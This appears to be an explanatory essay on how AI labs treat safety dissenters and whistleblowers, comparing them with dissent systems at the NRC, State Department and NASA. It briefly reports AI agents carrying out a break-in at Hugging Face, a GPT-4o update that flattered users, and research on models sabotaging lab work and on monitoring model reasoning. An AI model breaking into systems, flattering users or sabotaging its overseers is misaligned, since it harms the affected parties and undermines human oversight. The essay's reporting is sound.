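Kokotajlo and Hilton were among the thirteen people who signed the open letter of June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did withheld their names. VentureBeat reprinted the letter, which asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

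1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested pay.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
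4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate some leaks and let the employee decide whether the other processes had failed. The signers tried to limit this by agreeing that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

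OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee. The hotline met part of the second principle, but Altman was still on the committee.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers called the company reckless without giving many details. The complaint is reasonable, but the signers were protesting agreements that stopped them from giving details. That August, Kokotajlo was a little more specific. He told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI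 did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, gave far more detail, which thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #8* recounts. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI protected its technology poorly against foreign spies, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says HR officially warned him for this and later told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The main official reason was a leak six months earlier, when he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He also says that, before he was fired, interviewers asked about his team's loyalty to the company and his activity during the November 2023 board crisis.

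OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. If his account of the warning is right, OpenAI punished him for informing its board.

### An executive and an engineer

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues stress that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objection, but the timing is weak evidence. A safety executive's job is to object to risky products, so any who is fired will probably have objected to something recently.

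Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an early xAI employee. Kim says Elon Musk expected the company to test its models properly, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected safeguards for the chatbot Grok. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately comment when Kim sued in June 2026, and his claims remain allegations. The Center for AI Safety had named him its president the week before he sued, so he has a professional reason to emphasize safety over any other cause of his dismissal.

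Kim's lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". They probably chose these words because xAI fired him before SB 53 took effect, so he had to rely on California's older law about reporting violations.

### Three researchers at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

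The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed the company to work with an outside evaluator. On September 12, Altman had also called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) concluded that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch leads the whistleblower group AIWI, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

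OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds the company's statement that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not published the details. The researchers described what it told them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
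|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked |

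On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Those concerns were about monitoring, which often means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so people can notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. The researchers urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak".

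OpenAI replied the next day that it had fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it had made "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

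Two weeks later, the Journal described OpenAI's investigation in an article that Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly inspected the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets, because police had earlier arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

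Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. Someone leaking a model's design might use them, but so might someone who wants to keep an innocent conversation safe from hackers. Ilya Sutskever used a disappearing email in 2023 to send OpenAI's directors his memo about Altman. Deleting the messages removed the best evidence of what the researchers had told Greenblatt. Greenblatt presumably remembers what they said, but anyone who doubts the researchers will probably doubt him too.

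On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers set a deadline of November 13. By early December neither OpenAI nor the lawmakers appeared to have published a reply. The letter had no legal force. Casar's office had already complained that OpenAI withheld information he requested about its security incidents.

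The cause of the dismissals remains disputed. OpenAI may have legal and security reasons not to publish its evidence, but these don't explain why it wouldn't tell Korbak in writing which of his messages to METR broke a rule. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders. That explanation is less obvious in Wang's case, since she wasn't METR's contact. But she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July that used it.

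Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI might have found real violations and punished them more harshly because the researchers had criticized the company. An outside reviewer could test this by looking at how OpenAI treated people who broke the same rules but had never criticized it.

### Warnings before the break-in

The House Democrats' letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

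This failure differs from a dismissal, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI punished either employee. The information reached people who had the power to act on it but were also responsible for the release schedule. A manager in that position can believe the information and still decide to take the risk.

On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with new monitoring systems, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees were asking for something useful. But OpenAI built the new systems after it knew what the agents had done, so the replay may overstate how much warning it would have had at the time.

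### Leaving and saying why

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous three years, and he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

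*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers had also resigned publicly from both companies in February. Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. This is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can criticize its direction openly, but the company has thousands of employees, and outsiders don't know what happened to the two afterwards. Coxon wrote mainly about the race between companies and did not publish internal documents, so his case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat someone who gave technical evidence to an outsider.

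Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies usually say as little as possible before doing so.

Coxon gained a huge audience by resigning, but he could no longer look at test results or ask a colleague why a safeguard was missing. The three OpenAI researchers had been trying to change the company from inside, and two of them had worked on its most important safety investigation of the year.

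### What would a chilling effect look like?

None of this can show how often labs punish people for raising concerns. Reporters hear about a researcher who loses her job, but seldom about one whose manager agrees with her and delays a test. Suppose staff at one lab raise 500 concerns in a year and staff at another raise 10. If each lab fires three people over them, newspapers will report three firings at each, although raising a concern is 50 times as risky at the second lab. Most of the known dismissals happened at OpenAI, which might treat critics worse than its rivals do, employ more of them, or get more attention from reporters.

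The cases are more useful for finding unclear rules. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Balesni in 2026 both said they had checked material for sensitive details before sharing it with outsiders. OpenAI fired both anyway, more than two years apart, so it apparently still had not agreed with its safety researchers about what counted as sensitive. The problem is worst for someone like Korbak, who couldn't do his job without giving METR information.

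A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they fear punishment. Suppose a colleague of Korbak's hears that he lost his job over the way he talked to METR, but not which remarks led to it. Her safest course is to tell METR as little as possible. This would be true even if Korbak really had leaked a secret, because she still wouldn't know what she was allowed to say.

From outside, this could look like an improvement, just as a hotline that receives few reports can. The signs would be small, such as slower answers to evaluators' questions, more conversations that go through lawyers, and a larger share of anonymous reports. OpenAI could check whether these changed after October 1. It could also give staff written examples of what they may and may not tell an evaluator, which would help whether or not it was right to fire the three researchers.

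## Which practices help believers disagree with their leaders?

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The updated model flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and wrote that releasing it had been the wrong call.

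The testers had no misconduct to report but were dissenting, which means openly disagreeing with a decision or direction, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Most disagreement at a safety-minded lab is probably like this, about how much a worrying test result matters or whether a safeguard is ready. Whistleblower channels handle it badly, because an investigator who finds no wrongdoing will close the case. A dissenter needs someone to weigh her argument before the decision is final, and her job needs to be safe even if her argument is rejected.

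### What one ally does

Psychologist Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes an experiment that measured how hard it is to disagree alone. Asch put each student in a room with six to eight others and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for him, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge the lines without this pressure make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 students he tested gave the group's wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

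Increasing the majority beyond three people made little difference. Students gave wrong answers 31.8 percent of the time against three opponents and 31.2 percent against fifteen. But a single ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors fell to 9 percent even when the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority.

Asch also took the ally away after six rounds. When the ally joined the majority, students gave in about as often as if they had never had one. When the ally left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

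A textbook from Macmillan describes later work by Vernon Allen and John Levine, who found that even an ally who seemed poorly qualified, such as one who wore thick glasses, helped people resist the majority. Their research also suggested that almost any dissenter helped on matters of fact, but that on matters of opinion people needed an ally who shared their view. Whether a model is safe enough to release is partly a matter of opinion, so one eccentric critic may not make it much easier for a quiet colleague with different doubts to speak up.

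Asch's students were strangers to the group, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. An engineer who doubts a release may have to contradict the person who sets her pay, so the pressure on her is probably stronger. But she can recheck the data and look for allies before the meeting. The experiments are good evidence that a lone dissenter is in a much weaker position than a pair, but their percentages won't hold at an AI lab. At Anthropic, the two employees who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon when he resigned may have made it easier for others to agree publicly too.

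### Pretending to disagree

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan, whatever she thinks of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments attributed to three other people, but the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and he made the same arguments in both cases.

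When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered other views. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and measured the number and quality of the solutions they proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate. Nemeth explained in an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

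Devil's advocates can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used a formal debate between opposing plans, but they took longer. The experiment didn't include a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's results.

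A lab that wants better decisions should find out who actually disagrees and ask them to make their case. This is harder when everyone joined for the same reasons, and a lab that can't find a sincere critic on its staff may need to invite one from outside.

### Why insiders get a better hearing

Outside critics have a disadvantage too, because people can be more defensive when an outsider criticizes their group. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002), Australians read critical comments about Australia from either another Australian or a foreigner. They tolerated the Australian's criticism surprisingly well but reacted defensively to the foreigner's. The same happened with criticism of university students. Readers thought the insider's criticism was more legitimate and constructive.

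Outsiders who know a group well can still meet defensiveness when they criticize it. *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (University of Queensland, 2004) found that foreigners who had lived in Australia for years met as much defensiveness as those who had never visited. Insiders can lose some of their advantage too. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticize the group in front of outsiders.

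Thürmer and McCrea (2021) write in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that most of the early experiments were too small to be reliable. They ran a larger one, with methods fixed in advance, and found the same preference for inside critics. But people who belonged to neither group showed this preference even more strongly, which suggests that it comes less from loyalty than from a general feeling that people shouldn't criticize groups they don't belong to.

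If this applies to AI labs, staff will listen more readily to a colleague than to an outside evaluator such as METR, even when both make the same point. A critic who shares the lab's beliefs may therefore be the best person to deliver bad news, including an outsider's findings. Staff will be less willing to listen to her if she has already told a newspaper.

### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

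The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has one of the most detailed systems for handling dissent. An employee who objects to a draft can file a written "non-concurrence" before it becomes final. A recent NRC paper proposing that the commissioners change reactor inspections mentioned such an objection so they could consider it.

An employee who disagrees with a decision the agency has already made can file a "differing professional opinion". NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

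1. She normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she explains in writing what is wrong with the agency's position, what could happen if it stays in place, and what the agency could do instead.
2. A panel of usually three experts examines the issue. One comes from a list she supplies, and none should have authority over her. Her motives are not supposed to affect the review.
3. The panel reports to a senior manager, usually the head of the office that made the decision. He gives her his decision and reasons in writing, but he doesn't have to follow the panel.
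4. She can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

The 2023 rules set a target of 135 business days, about six months, for a decision and a further 77 for an appeal. If she loses, she still has to do the work the decision requires.

The main weakness of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) process for reviewing staff dissent is its limited independence. *NRC’s Decision Making*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the agency, notes that the dissenter can nominate only one member of the review panel, which can't give her a majority. A bigger problem is that the person who makes the final decision often runs the office she is criticizing.

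Panels sometimes side with dissenters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two such cases. One dissenter said the NRC had wrongly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia plant in Washington State. The other said the NRC had penalized the Cooper plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule. The process helped one employee who wanted the agency to be stricter and another who wanted it to be more lenient. But the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) rejected at least one of the Columbia dissenter's points as unsubstantiated.

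It's less clear how often managers change their decisions. NRC (2014) reported that employees had filed 28 of these opinions since 2004 and that managers had decided 24, but it didn't report how many dissenters won. The agency surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision.

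### Do NRC staff trust the system?

The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, according to a study of reprisal that the agency released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In the 2015 survey, about 15 percent said they wouldn't use the formal dissent processes, and 82 percent of those feared negative consequences. About a third of all employees thought that using the processes hurt people's careers, and about half didn't know whether it did.

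The evidence on actual punishment is thin. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings just after filing non-concurrences, but couldn't show that the filings were the cause. Some dissenters surveyed for the reprisal study believed the agency had reassigned them or excluded them from work activities.

The NRC blacked out the numbers from that survey, saying it was protecting the dissenters' anonymity. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) published an uncensored page he had obtained from inside the agency. In 2016, everyone who answered about differing professional opinions said they had suffered a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledged that this may have been only one person.

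He concluded that staff were afraid to speak, but the study's author thought the data didn't prove it. Both rely on small or indirect samples. Still, the NRC has measured fear among its staff for decades and published much of what it found, including embarrassing results, and no AI lab has published anything similar.

### The Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, after diplomats protested against the invasion of Cambodia. The department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) promises American employees "serious, high-level review and response" when they disagree with policy. Under the department's rules, the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, must answer and has 30 to 60 working days to reply in full.

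In *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* describes the yearly number as small but notes that secrecy makes the messages hard to count.

The best-known message came in 1971, before the channel formally existed. Staff at the American consulate in Dhaka, under Archer Blood, urged President Nixon to act against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon didn't change his policy, and Blood soon lost his post.

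Berndt and Holzer say that other messages have led officials to adapt or delay policies. Both worked for the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel. The recent messages that might support their claim are still classified, so outsiders can't check it. Officials can also easily send a quick, polite reply without reconsidering anything.

### NASA's separate chain of engineers

In January 2003, foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers didn't pursue the requests, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam. They recommended giving an independent group of engineers control over technical requirements and any exceptions to them, because program managers were also responsible for cost and schedule.

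NASA responded by creating what it calls technical authority. Senior engineers, safety officials and doctors oversee each program but report to their own superiors, outside the program's chain of command. If they disagree with a program manager, the dispute goes up both chains, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary. NASA asks for a prompt answer but sets no standard deadline. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an NRC review that looked at other agencies' systems, reports that NASA also accepts anonymous dissent and has an ombudsman.

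The system had an early test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but didn't fight the launch further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight can't show that the risk was acceptable.

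Dissenting engineers at NASA had more success in February 2009. A valve had broken on an earlier flight, and they weren't satisfied that another failure would be harmless. After a review of almost 14 hours, managers postponed the next launch, which took place in March after more tests. This is the clearest example at any of the three agencies of internal disagreement changing a decision. The engineers had an advantage over a typical dissenter because challenging the program was their job and the program manager didn't control their careers.

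### What AI labs have published

None of the leading AI labs appears to have published a system as complete as any of these. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, comes closest on access to information. The April 2025 version says that OpenAI will record its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and that employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation. The framework doesn't give employees a right to attach an objection to the release decision or to get an answer to it before the release.

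In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. The team accepted the main conclusion but criticized some of the reasoning. Publishing this internal criticism is useful because it lets readers see where the company's experts disagreed. But Anthropic assigned the team to do the review, which isn't the same as letting any employee comment and requiring an answer.

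There appears to be no public record of how many employees at any major lab objected to a release, or of a release that changed because they did. No lab seems to have published detailed guidance on what current staff may say in public or tell an outside evaluator. The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI show why staff might want that guidance. Labs may have better private arrangements, but those can't reassure outsiders.

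### What dissent costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Mike King, the NRC's top manager, complained that his agency had spent too long on objections that often mattered little to safety. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), a report from a group that wants faster licensing of new reactors, cites former NRC officials who made a similar point. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026). It now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and reviewers set aside their other work.

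The agency tried the faster process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days instead of the usual 59. Two cases are too few to show whether the reviews were as good. The agency also made the change under pressure from a presidential order to speed up licensing, so managers may label awkward objections unimportant. But the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten formal objections at most, so even the slower process was probably a modest burden overall. A lab could fit a review of a week or two before a major release more easily than one of six months.

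Written dissent can also leak. In 2017 about a thousand State Department employees signed a Dissent Channel message against President Trump's travel ban, and drafts reached the press before they submitted it. Trump's press secretary said the signers should "get with the program" or leave. Berndt and Holzer argue that leaks turn the channel into a political weapon, which makes leaders less willing to listen. A lab's lawyers might also worry that a written objection will help someone sue the company after an accident. Southern Baptist leaders received similar legal advice about reports of abuse, and that advice kept them ignorant of things they needed to know.

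The hardest drawback to notice is that dissent can become a ritual in which employees file objections, managers thank them, and nothing changes. Harrison's interviewees widely agreed that the NRC should keep its dissent processes even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That is a decent reason to have them, but it also means nobody has to notice if they stop influencing decisions.

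Counting objections, like counting hotline reports, won't reveal the problem Harrison recognized. A lab could instead review each objection a year later to see whether the dissenter was right, regardless of who won at the time. If dissenters were often right but managers almost never changed their minds, the hearings were only for show.
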